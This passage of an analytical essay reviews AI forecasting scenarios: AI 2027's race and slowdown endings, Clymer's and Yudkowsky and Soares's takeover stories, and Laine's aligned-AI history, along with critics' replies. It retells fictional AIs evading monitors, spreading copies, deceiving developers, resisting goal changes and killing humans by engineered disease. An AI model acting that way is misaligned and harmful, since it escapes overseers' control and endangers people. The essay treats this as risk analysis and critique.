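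Many readers thought the team had underestimated China. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained expected China to have a better chance of matching or overtaking America, and Max Harms, who had written a long commentary on the scenario, doubted that China would clearly fall behind at all. The team answered in the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which relies on estimates of who owns the world's advanced AI chips:

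| Owner | Share of the world's advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 75% |
| China, 2024 | 15% |
| All other countries, 2024 | 10% |
| Google | About 15% |
| OpenAI | 5 to 10% |
| DeepSeek | Barely 1% |
| Leading American project, forecast for 2026–27 | 15 to 20% |
| Chinese national project, forecast for 2027 | 10% |

America has five times as many chips as China but splits them among many companies. The team expected China to put two-thirds of its chips into one project and so stay only three to six months behind. By the team's 2026 review, China had not pooled its chips this way, which by the same reasoning should help America.

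China can't easily make up the difference. The best chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which depends on equipment from America and its allies. America has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022, and the team estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60% more for compute as a result. China's own chipmaker, SMIC, lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The team doesn't expect China to produce large numbers of competitive chips until the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if America enforces its controls strictly.

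Chinese talent doesn't change the team's conclusion. In its model of AI research, having 1,000 times as many researchers, each as good as the best human, would speed up progress only 25-fold, because experiments need chips. China might have two to four times America's talent, which the team says "barely even registers" on this scale.

That seems too strong. Since 1,000 to the power of 0.47 is about 25, doubling the talent would speed up research about 1.4-fold and quadrupling it about 1.9-fold, if the same curve holds for smaller changes. Those are useful gains against a rival with only one and a half to two times as much compute. A better reason to discount talent is that AIs do the research from 2027 on, so the number of researchers depends on the number of chips.

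The argument depends on American policy and on when the intelligence explosion comes. The team concedes that China would be in a strong position if it came in the 2030s. The team also complains that the agency enforcing the chip controls has a budget of only $200 million, when one estimate put the cost of fixing enforcement at $57 million. When Harms doubted that the Trump administration would make sensible AI policy, the team pointed to the administration's recent decision to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but the administration reversed that decision within months. Anthropic agrees that compute is the most important ingredient, and says Chinese labs have stayed close through talent, loopholes in the controls and copying from American models. Anthropic competes with those labs, so it has an interest in the controls.

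Other countries barely affect either ending. European leaders hold summits and call for their own AI effort, Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures", and most of the world watches uneasily. Their small role is partly justified, since by the team's figures these countries own a tenth of the chips. But Taiwan makes the chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and AI 2027 never explores what either country might demand in return.

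In the slowdown ending, China fears an insurmountable American lead and considers war, but waits. In its takeaways, AI 2027 says that the race will end in war, a deal or effective surrender. Both endings include a deal, so neither shows what would happen if China attacked first.

A reader called Yitzi wrote an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The team replied that this could well happen. If each shock has a 30% chance, none is likely enough to include in a story built from the most likely next steps, but at least one probably occurs (a chance of about 66% if the three are independent). This is a fair account of the method, but it also means that both endings are set in a world that is less likely than not, one in which nothing unrelated to AI goes badly wrong.

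### The luck in the slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, one changed vote saves humanity from Agent-4, but a lot more has to go right afterwards. Agent-4 lets OpenBrain lock the memory its copies share, and the isolated copies then fail to keep their accounts consistent. A few dozen outside experts join the project, and within about three months the enlarged team has trained an aligned model. Rival executives accept the merger, China doesn't attack, and nobody on the committee seizes power.

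OpenBrain's staff can't tell whether the last steps worked. When Safer-4 arrives in April 2028, the researchers have a safety case and tests that look sound, but AIs wrote most of both. Some researchers beg for more time and don't get it, because DeepCent is close behind. The scenario's writers then simply decide that Safer-4 is aligned.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked why Agent-4 doesn't resist when OpenBrain catches it. Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity, so it could read the discussions about its own misbehavior. Kokotajlo had considered this objection while writing but kept the story as it was. He suggested that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics, that the committee might decide where it couldn't see, and that trying to escape would be very risky. He also conceded that if Agent-4 could talk its way out, readers could take this as an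 objection to the slowdown ending, since the race ending already shows an AI succeeding that way.

This ending's reliance on luck is not a serious fault, because AI 2027 never called the ending likely. It claimed only that if humans keep control from this starting point, they probably do it roughly like this. To challenge that claim, a critic would have to find an easier route to the same result. But the optimistic assumptions should worry anyone who hopes that an AI company can reach a good outcome by racing first and correcting itself later.

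### The choices that the endings leave out

AI 2027 gives readers a red button for the race and a green one for the slowdown, which makes the October vote look like the whole decision. Buterin criticized the common assumption that the only path forward is to build one dominant AI, make sure it is aligned, and win the race. Kokotajlo (2025) agreed with him in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. America does follow that path in the slowdown ending.

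The story mentions other paths but doesn't follow them. In December 2027, diplomats discuss a full pause, a joint international project and a regulator modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. To check compliance, inspectors could confirm that chips are switched off, which is simple but very expensive, or devices built into the chips could report what the chips are doing, with each country helping to design and install them. Each side would assume that the other had hidden some datacenters, but a hidden site with 5% of the earlier compute could do AI research only about 5% as fast. The AIs are confident that a scheme like this could work, but neither government wants to be seen as giving in, so nothing happens.

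A treaty in 2027 is thus technically possible in the team's story, but politicians reject it. The writers say that they explored many other branches and aren't attached to this one. They offered $2,500 for good alternative scenarios, and their site links to one by David Abecassis, who advised them early on. Still, most readers see only the two endings, and neither includes the kind of agreement that the team later came to recommend.

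### Could people defend themselves?

Buterin accepted most of the story for the sake of argument but disputed the last step of the race ending, in which Consensus-1 kills everyone with a biological attack. He argued that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. People might also wear devices that make and inject treatments against any infection. He thought an attack would still be extremely dangerous but would be unlikely to kill everyone cleanly.

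Kokotajlo conceded part of this. He expects real events to be "a lot less... clean" than the story and could imagine a messy war instead, and he said the team had felt pressure to keep things short and simple. But he questioned who would build the defenses. In the race ending every leading AI is misaligned, and those AIs could neglect the few projects that would stop them while generously funding the rest.

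In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, suggested a way to catch AIs that sabotage work on defenses. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defenses and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train against it. Kokotajlo replied by comparing the AI to OpenAI. He said the public doesn't want OpenAI to gain enormous unaccountable power, and outside experts could easily list reforms that it isn't making. But few people conclude that the company is malicious, because there are always innocent explanations.

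Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, pointed out that OpenBrain has much more power over its AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. A whole company that was suspicious and wanted defenses would be more like the government and most of society pressing OpenAI together. Kokotajlo accepted this and said he had pictured leaders who trusted the AI and only a few worried employees. Buterin's defenses would therefore help most in a company that already distrusted its AI, and such a company might well have voted for the slowdown.

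Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about timing. Kokotajlo thought that an aligned AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of each other, but he expected aligning an AI to set a company back by more than that. Davidson replied that a six-month lag hardly matters if building factories and equipment takes years. He took this as a reason not to merge every company into one project, which is what the President does in the slowdown ending.

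Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a short alternative scenario running to about 2035. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the protective tools. In his view, nobody would have the technical ability to build them until 2028, and by then OpenBrain and its AI might already be working against anyone who tried.

### Would AI change the world that fast?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because companies and institutions adapt slowly even to very good tools. If they are right, robots could not be in every country by 2029.

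The policy writer Anton Leicht made the related argument that progress will slow down by itself as AI becomes more important, because companies will spend more of their compute on serving customers and less on research, and the public will push back. Kokotajlo's team agreed that these effects are real but replied that the crucial year of AI research happens out of public view, before most people use the results. Leicht objected that investors and governments will want to see successful products before they pay for ever larger datacenters. The team thought private demonstrations would be enough for one year, and cited Safe Superintelligence, a company worth $30 billion that had never released a product.

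This reply holds only if the intelligence explosion is short. Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, noted that the team thinks superintelligence would take about 100 years without help from AI and about one year with it. Every part of the research would have to speed up enormously, and a single slow part could make the forecast wrong. The team endorsed a reply from Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who argued that once an AI is better than the best human researchers at everything, no task is left that only people can do, so the one serious limit is compute for experiments. Greenblatt thought better judgment might let an AI get much more out of that compute. The median employee of an AI company probably uses it a tenth as effectively as the best one, so an AI that exceeded the best employee by two such gaps would use it 100 times as effectively as that employee. Nobody knows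 whether skill at choosing experiments can rise that far.

In 2025 the AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Later that year the two groups agreed in a joint statement that AI will remain a normal technology until it can do roughly everything people can, and that an AI with such abilities, if it arrived soon and people deployed it, would not be a normal technology. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about when such an AI will arrive, and METR's estimates from 2026 favor Kokotajlo's side. Slow adoption could still delay its effects. In the endings, governments deploy AI quickly because they fear each other, so a treaty or a strong public backlash would slow deployment even if the research went as fast as the team expects.

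### Could the story help bring itself about?

A government that reads about an unavoidable AI race might decide to speed up its own AI development. AI 2027 denies any such intention in a footnote and says that its writers "hope that what we depict does not come to pass". In a discussion of *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a commenter cited this footnote and Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI over safety. Gyges replied that someone who leaves a company over safety probably still shares most of its views about which dangers are real.

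The magazine Inference made a similar suggestion in its review of *AI 2027*, which recommended reading the scenario both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction that grew out of the AI labs' beliefs. The team's good intentions don't settle this objection, since a warning about a race can spread the belief that the race has begun. But the companies had announced their plans for superintelligence before the scenario came out, and silence about the race wouldn't stop them.

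The other version of this worry is that stories of scheming AIs might teach language models to scheme, since the models learn from text on the internet. AI 2027 itself remarks that science fiction clichés seem to show up in the behavior of AI models. In 2025 the team nonetheless published a post called *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The team's theory of Agent-4 gives some support for this view, because it holds that training on hard tasks wears away the model's initial helpful, honest character. If this is right, Agent-4 would go wrong whatever stories it had read. If a model's early character matters more than the team thinks, the stories matter more too, but a company could leave them out of its training data.

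### Who read it, and what they took from it

The scenario reached far beyond AI researchers. In its first weeks the team gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI, and 166,000 people watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Video adaptations later drew millions of views. A *New York Times* column covered the scenario, as did The Star in Malaysia, whose article *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quotes Kokotajlo as predicting AIs "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". His median had already moved to 2028, but journalists who heard him put it that way understandably took the title as a firm prediction.

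Many readers remember only one ending. The NESS's blog post *The AI 2027 Scenario* (January 2026) introduces the scenario as an AI explosion that leads to human extinction. This is understandable, since the AI 2027 team found the race ending most plausible, but it leaves out the warning about rule by a small committee.

Chinese-language coverage left out much more. Within a day of AI 2027's publication, the technology outlet New Intelligence Era posted an article on WeChat, and the large news sites Sina Finance and The Paper also ran it. The article's timeline listed the milestones up to Agent-5 but removed everything about China, including the theft of Agent-2 and the role of DeepCent. A video on Bilibili, China's closest equivalent of YouTube, told most of the slowdown ending but skipped the Chinese protests of 2030. Another uploader translated the first part of the Patel interview but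 stopped before the section on the race with China.

Small blogs were franker. One covered the theft, the race and both endings under the title "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article", and had 24 views two weeks later. Chinese readers could still open the original website without special software, although it describes a coup against the Communist Party. The writers probably censored themselves, though an editor or official could also have asked for the cuts.

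The most popular Chinese discussion of AI 2027, on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, had about 155,000 views. Several commenters objected that the story treats China as the villain, and some suspected that it was meant to influence American policy. A Chinese official would find better grounds for suspicion in the slowdown ending, where a treaty that looks fair to both sides conceals a plan, known to the White House, to replace China's government. Kokotajlo's team doesn't endorse that treaty, but the story could make Chinese leaders less willing to accept a real one.

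There is little evidence that the endings changed policy. The most prominent known reader is US Vice President JD Vance, who told Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, an earlier guest of Douthat's, and worried about "this stuff". When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

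## Takeover endings by other authors

Two other stories from 2025 also end with misaligned AI in control of the world, but people in them don't get the years of luxury that come before the killing in *AI 2027*. AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer wrote one, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote the other as the middle part of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) describes a similar takeover to help readers imagine AI suddenly becoming superhuman through methods that already existed.

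### Clymer's survivors

In Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), an AI called U3 automates research at the company that built it. Under pressure from rivals, the company mostly ignores signs that U3's goals are wrong. U3 quietly takes control of the company's systems and spreads copies of itself abroad. It then tricks major powers into a war and releases engineered diseases that make societies collapse around the world.

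A few people survive. U3 outgrows what remains of human governments, using hidden industrial bases it had prepared and help from people it recruited. Eventually it confines the survivors to managed environments, and its control of Earth is secure. Humanity does not go extinct, but far more people die than the half that Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected on average in a takeover.

Confining the survivors makes some sense for an AI that has already taken over. In the debate about the race ending, Soares argued that even an indifferent AI would kill people to stop them from building a rival. People in a managed environment can't build one, and keeping them alive takes almost no resources. U3 would still need a reason to keep them alive, perhaps curiosity or slight concern for them, because by then they are of little use to it.

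U3 also ends up with much less industry than Consensus-1 has in 2030, since it wrecks the human economy instead of inheriting a booming one. If its bases started with a thousandth of today's industry and doubled it every year, they would need ten years to match today's level. That growth rate is roughly what Binder calculated for fully automated industry using existing methods. U3 can win long before reaching today's level, because the surviving governments have lost most of their industry.

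Clymer presents the story as a disturbingly plausible nightmare and a warning, but doesn't expect AI to progress so fast or be so hard to control. The two years it covers began in early 2025 and are nearly over without such a takeover, so the story is now useful mainly as a description of how one might happen.

### Sable's first three years

In the story by Yudkowsky and Soares, a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which starts to reason in a way the company's monitors can't follow. Copies of Sable spread through customers' networks and quietly gather money, computers and influence. Sable then causes a pandemic that gives people cancer, and they turn to a smaller version of Sable for treatment.

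In the scenario retold in SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a tenth of the world's population is dead within six months. Every graphics chip on Earth is running a smaller version of the AI Sable, because it needs an hour per patient to analyze the genome and propose a personal cure. People willingly hand over the world's compute and even work out how to run the AI more efficiently. The deaths leave so many jobs empty that nobody objects to automation any more. A year later the cancers come back, and factories make humanoid robots to replace the workers who die.

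Sable designed the disease so that Sable could choose whom to save. It still needs people to maintain the infrastructure it runs on, so it keeps a shrinking workforce alive as its own robots take over. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 also needs human workers for a while, but it pays them very well.

Sable isn't yet a superintelligence during these years. It tried early on to make itself smarter but ran into the alignment problem, since training would have changed its goals. Agent-4 gets past this obstacle in about a month, while Sable takes three years. By then, Sable understands its own thinking well enough to write a better version of itself that keeps its memories and preferences. That version writes a still better one, and superintelligence follows quickly.

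The Sable story depends less on superhuman powers than it first appears to, because the world loses control before the most speculative technology arrives. While it still can't redesign itself, Sable makes people dependent on it and removes the resistance to its robots.

### Boiling oceans and a wall of galaxies

The superintelligence finds human machines crude and turns to molecular engineering. In about a week it builds "neo-ribosomes", artificial versions of the structures that make proteins in living cells. It uses them to make machines as strong as diamond from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, all available from the air. The machines copy themselves, perhaps as often as once an hour.

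That is more than 5,000 times as fast as the 7.6-month doubling time implied by *AI 2027*. Without limits on growth, one gram of such machines would outweigh the oceans after about 80 hours. Materials and heat would slow the growth, and in the story heat is the main limit. Fusion reactors multiply until the planet can't cool itself fast enough, so the superintelligence lets the Earth get hotter. A surface gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a planet at 300°C would shed about 16 times as much heat as the Earth does today. The oceans boil away, which absorbs more heat during the burst of power generation.

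Yudkowsky and Soares think the superintelligence probably kills the remaining people on purpose, but they also describe how people would die if it didn't. The heat might kill them, or solar collectors might cover the farmland. If neither happened, a swarm of solar panels around the sun would block its light.

It then turns the Earth and the other solid planets into computers, factories and probes for travel to other stars. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an advanced AI could pull hydrogen out of a star and fuse it in reactors that capture nearly all of the energy. A computer could use a star's entire output, and the result would be an enormous mind.

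Sable's successor hurries because the supply of stars is finite and distant galaxies are receding. Agent-5 instead waits for years, since a short delay would lose it only a tiny fraction of the universe. The two choices are consistent, because people can still stop Agent-5, while Sable's successor faces no such risk and gains nothing from waiting. Like Consensus-1, Sable's successor also doesn't care enough about people to accept even a tiny loss for their sake.

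As the probes spread, they may destroy alien life before it develops a civilization. Far away, some aliens may have built superintelligences that share their values. These aliens survive, but after hundreds of millions of years they find their expansion blocked by galaxies that the AI from Earth has already claimed. They see what those galaxies could have been and wish that humans had never existed. Yudkowsky and Soares support the idea with simple models, including one by the economist Robin Hanson, in which multiple civilizations arise very far apart.

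Readers learn much less about why the AI builds all this. Its training rewarded it for seeking knowledge and using resources efficiently, and in a one-line answer on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe its preferences as "weird and unintended". The computers, reactors and probes don't reveal its goals, because they would be useful for nearly any goal. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the world of 2035 follows closely from the drives that Agent-4 picked up in training. The vaguer account is easier to defend, but it makes it harder to judge whether such an AI would really have no use for people.

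### Records of humanity

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to keep nothing of humanity alive, though they allow for some odd exceptions. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they argue that a superintelligence could do science without feeling curious, just as a chess program wins without longing to win. Even if it did value interesting things, it could probably build minds more interesting than ours from the same matter. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, they similarly answer the hope that AI would protect us as conservationists protect wildlife. They argue that the wish to preserve nature is a peculiar human drive, and that an AI will have peculiar drives of its own.

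Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that an AI might still care about its own history and so store human brains, or a digital file of how their atoms were arranged, and occasionally run a copy of someone in a controlled setting. They don't count any of this as a good outcome.

The most plausible way they know for humans to go on living is for the AI to keep records of them and sell a copy to a distant alien civilization that its probes meet. The aliens then run digital humans for their own purposes, and the people in this "alien zoo" can debate whether everyone really died. Unlike the aliens in Greenblatt's argument about the race ending, these buyers want only a record, so the AI has no need to keep anyone alive.

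Clymer's survivors are better off than the people in these records, since they have their own bodies and continuous lives. But Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't call Clymer's ending happy either, because they think an AI that did value something like humans would probably value it in a way that was horrible for the humans.

### What the ending of the Sable story is for

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* that the scenario "isn't a prediction". Elsewhere they call the last chapter their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible", and in the coda to the story they do predict that humanity loses. These statements are about different parts of the story, and their confidence rises as the claims get broader:

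| Part of the story | How Yudkowsky and Soares treat it |
|---|---|
| Sable's route out of Galvanic and through the pandemic | One arbitrary path among many |
| A start in the near future | Easier to write; the real timing is uncertain |
| Neo-ribosomes, star mining and other named technologies | Best guesses, all speculative in a sense |
| Technology close to the limits of physics | An easier call than which technologies |
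| Consequences beyond the Earth | Very likely |
| Humanity loses if an arms race leads to superintelligence | A genuine prediction |

Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you pick this setup?* that they chose their story's opening because it was plausible and easy to write. Real history is full of strange details that would make a story harder to believe. Someone describing social media or obesity to people in 1925, most of whom had never listened to a radio or driven a car, would first have to change their listeners' whole picture of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

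*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that the writers slowed the story down because they expected readers to find a faster version less believable. In the faster version, Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have jumped from the first training run to the boiling oceans, leaving out the pandemic and the robots. The writers think this version is entirely possible.

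### Many paths to one place

Yudkowsky and Soares think that humanity would lose to a superintelligence. They call this outcome an easy call and the route to it a hard one, and they argue by analogy with chess. Someone playing against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can be sure of losing but can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish.

Probability theory allows this. If each possible path *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ, and *r*ᵢ is the chance that this path ends in ruin, the total chance of ruin is

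P(ruin) = Σ *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ.

If there are a hundred equally likely paths and 95 of them lead to extinction, a story about any one path has a 99% chance of being wrong, even though extinction has a 95% chance of happening. Adding details to a story makes the story less likely, but not its ending.

The conclusion depends on evidence that nearly all paths end the same way, and one story covers only one path. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing, but say they didn't have the time or space. They sketch three other openings instead. In one, a breakthrough in memory or learning produces a much more general AI. In another, progress stalls for years until researchers find a better algorithm. In the last, AI improves gradually and people keep patching its faults, until on an ordinary day the AIs become able to push people aside.

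All of these paths assume that the AI has goals nobody intended and becomes strong enough to pursue them against our will. If alignment turns out to be fairly easy, most of the paths become safer at once. A hundred stories would therefore provide much less evidence than their number suggests, unless they also differed on those assumptions.

The chess comparison makes a good case that people would lose a serious conflict with a superintelligence. It is less helpful on what a trained AI would try to do, which is the main thing in dispute, because everyone knows that Stockfish is trying to win. Winning at chess also means trapping the other player's king, while an AI that had beaten us could leave us alive. Jakub Kraus, reviewing the book for Lawfare in December 2025, thought that it left both points open, along with what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists.

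### Does the story do the work of an argument?

Several reviewers thought the storytelling hid gaps like these. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that almost every chapter opens with a parable or is itself a story, and that the Sable story takes up one of the book's three parts. In the chapter on why AIs would be misaligned, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about a fictional AI called Mink, but found effectively no empirical research. They said the ideas might make good speculative fiction but were a poor guide for policy. They have a stake in the debate because they run a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

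The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also found the book's argument urgent but not well developed, and traced the parables to Yudkowsky's earlier fan fiction. Yudkowsky and Soares say they use parables because stories persuade in ways that "dry reason cannot", and because some readers feel the danger more strongly after imagining one path in detail. The critics worry about a similar effect. A reader who feels the danger more strongly hasn't learned anything new about how likely it is, and people tend to overestimate how likely detailed stories are.

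Yudkowsky and Soares answer that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, and that the story only shows how those arguments might fit together. If so, pointing out that one of Sable's tricks wouldn't work doesn't weaken the case, and the story supports the case only by showing that the arguments are compatible. The arguments are therefore a better target for critics than the story.

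Barnett and colleagues think those arguments can't be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its goals, because training would produce friendly words whatever its goals were. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. We dismiss that idea because we have no evidence for it. But we know a great deal about coworkers, who are human and had childhoods like ours, and much less about what training does to an AI.

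The two sides also read the same incidents differently. Yudkowsky and Soares list AIs that blackmailed someone in a test, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users into delusions, and see signs of alien drives. Their critics see human failings, as you might expect from models that learned from human writing. Both theories fit the incidents, so the incidents are weak evidence for choosing between them. Even human-like drives wouldn't be very reassuring in an AI nobody could overrule. Everyone also dies in the story of Agent-4, which wants knowledge, influence and approval, as many humans do.

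Clara Collier's *More Was Possible*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2025, addresses Sable more directly. It argues that the story depends on a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid and sharp jump from subhuman to superhuman AI. The book gives that idea two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't need a fast takeoff, and he and Soares describe their story as especially slow, which seems to fit that reply. But the slow part is Sable's spread around the world. Sable changes its way of thinking during a single overnight run, and superintelligence follows almost immediately once it can rewrite itself.

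Gradual progress makes the outcome less certain because it gives people several chances to notice a problem and fix it, but it doesn't guarantee safety, since people may not use those chances. In *AI 2027*, researchers see warning signs in the autumn and the committee votes to continue. Barnett and colleagues compare the middle stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend time at a similar level of power, where companies can find faults and correct them. Sable's story illustrates how an AI might get through that stage unnoticed, but it can't show that most AIs would.

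Transformer's *Book Review* also questions whether AIs with strange goals would have to exterminate people, because humans keep monkeys around when they could use the land for something else. A commenter replied that human activity threatens more than half of primate species, so monkeys are poor evidence of human restraint. As with the race ending, the question is whether an AI would care about people even slightly, and Sable's story assumes it would not.

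Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025) that the book's first two parts, which include the Sable story, were the best available explanation of the danger for a general audience. But he wasn't persuaded of the book's thesis and thought it failed to address crucial counterarguments. 80,000 Hours later retold the Sable story in a video. Its page of references, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists several critiques of the book, including the one by Barnett and colleagues.

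Yudkowsky and Soares invite anyone who doubts their story to write an equally detailed one in which things go well. In their experience, the AI in such stories is either too easy to align or too weak. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* partly supports this, since Kokotajlo's team admits that its alignment assumptions are optimistic. But disaster stories also rest on assumptions about the AI's goals, so the same test applies to their own story about Sable.

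## A History of the Future: aligned AI, slow change and the end of most work by 2040

Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) is close to the kind of story that Yudkowsky and Soares ask their doubters to write. In it, AI does what people tell it to do and every disease has a cure by the late 2030s, but almost nobody has a real job or any say in what happens next.

Laine, who blogs as L Rudolf L, posted the whole scenario on the forum LessWrong on 17 February 2025, about six weeks before *AI 2027* came out. Its three parts cover 2025 to 2027, 2027 to 2030 and 2030 to 2040. People learn to control the goals of AI in time, so the third part is about what happens to them when obedient machines do nearly all the work.

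### Why the AI obeys and the offices stay open

In the story, early tests show AI models resisting changes to their goals. Researchers then find training methods that make models corrigible, meaning willing to let their developers change them. By 2027, researchers can decide whether a new model will be corrigible. Anthropic also learns to edit goals directly. In one experiment, a model trying to write a sad novel hacks through mock security controls to stop software from making the plot happier. After researchers alter its internals, it tries just as hard to write a happy novel.

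One commenter worried that models would soon be able to recognize such tests, so passing them would prove little. When another reader remarked that this part of the story amounted to "and here, corrigibility is solved", the commenter agreed and asked for Laine's reasoning. Research does not yet justify Laine's optimism, so aligned AI is better understood as a premise of the story than as a forecast. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because alignment training had worked.

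Laine gives more reasons for the slow pace of change. By 2028 Anthropic has AIs that are superhuman at coding and mathematics, but their experiments need a lot of compute, and they don't seem vastly superhuman at "research taste", the judgment to choose experiments worth running. In offices, simple chains of AI prompts have already automated most routine digital tasks, so there is less left for more capable agents to automate. Managers want to keep their headcount, and their staff resist in many small ways. Companies that fire many people sometimes learn too late that one of them had been keeping an important project on course.

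Governments also stay in charge. A commenter expected Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to replace the US government, since they would control the robots. Laine answered that politicians are good at recognizing threats to their power, and that there is one government but several competing labs. The commenter still thought Washington would react too slowly. In the story, the US government has some leverage early on because the labs need its permits for datacenters and power connections and want Pentagon contracts.

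### What came true in 2025 and 2026

Laine's predictions about AI itself have mostly come true or proved too cautious. Anthropic released Claude 4 in spring 2025, as he predicted, and AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer. He expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of 2026. A proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was found with AI in November 2026.

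Several of Laine's political guesses were good too. He foresaw Washington's 2025 ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, though the ban didn't last. He thought Beijing would back openly available models to get other countries to build on them. By November 2026, The Record reported, so many American companies were using Chinese models that the Republican chairs of two House committees called it a security risk. Laine also predicted that AI would figure in the 2026 midterms without being a top issue. Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, found that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

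Laine wrongly had Anthropic keeping its largest Claude 4 model for internal use, but the company released Claude Opus 4 to the public. More importantly, he underestimated the speed of AI progress. In his story, OpenAI's best model in late 2026 is still weak at planning and finishing long tasks. In November 2026, METR reported that public models could complete half of a set of mostly software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Laine also had AI making Anthropic's researchers and engineers 60% more productive by mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold speedup of AI progress as a whole for November, which is a bigger effect because faster staff still have to wait for experiments.

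Research taste also seems to be arriving early. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks, and a fixed coding agent ran the experiments it designed. Claude used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Eight tasks are a small sample, but that efficiency had been doubling about every three months. In Laine's scenario, AIs still aren't vastly better than people at research taste in 2028, and his slow takeoff partly depends on that.

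One reader doubted that anyone could patch the world's old software once cheap AI could break into it. Laine had predicted that old code would become easier to attack, but he expected defenders to win by about 2030. So far the reader has a point. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that a review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI counted 217 marked fixed and another 4,866 that the company had reported to the software's maintainers.

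### Work without tasks

By 2030, office workers in rich countries spend a few hours a day joining a team meeting, checking on the AIs and approving the decisions that laws or contracts require a human to approve. They fill the rest of the day chatting or looking at their phones. Companies become friendlier or more viciously political because individual competence no longer matters.

Employers rarely fire anyone, but they don't hire new workers or replace those who retire. This hurts young people looking for a first job. Workers in countries such as India and the Philippines also lose out, because replacing a foreign call center with AI causes no political trouble at home.

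Governments help keep the empty jobs going. The EU passes a law in 2028 that requires human involvement in many corporate and government tasks, and some American Democrats want something similar. Critics say people will just rubber-stamp what the AI produces. Supporters reply that this is the point, since it gives people an income without much disruption. The critics ask why the country doesn't go straight to a basic income, and the supporters answer that it isn't rich enough yet. American growth reaches only 5% a year in 2031 and 2032.

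Scott Alexander found this the most interesting part of the scenario. In comments from February 2025, listed under *L Rudolf L* in an online index of his blog, he called it "a sort of vapid jobs program", with safety as the excuse, and compared it to the "hereditary fiefdoms" of American dockworkers. The arrangement is one of the more believable parts of the story, because it only requires managers, unions and politicians to behave as they already do. It doesn't last, because companies with idle staff have to compete with companies that have none, and some businesses run entirely by AI move to countries with looser rules.

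### From household robots to trillions of workers

Physical work changes later but much faster. OpenAI delivers about 15,000 household robots in 2029 and reaches a rate of a million a year in late 2031, when other makers are selling several million general-purpose robots for factories and other uses. Denain and Rivière's estimates for 2030 make these early figures look reasonable. After that the scenario measures robots by the number of human workers they could replace:

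| Year | Robot labor in the story |
|---|---|
| 2033 | 40 million humanoids shipped, doing the work of 80 million people |
| 2034 | Shipments equal to 240 million workers |
| 2035 | Shipments equal to 1.1 billion workers |
| 2036 | A total of 3 billion workers |
| 2037 | 15 billion |
| 2038 | 90 billion |
| 2039 | 600 billion |
| 2040 | 4.5 trillion |

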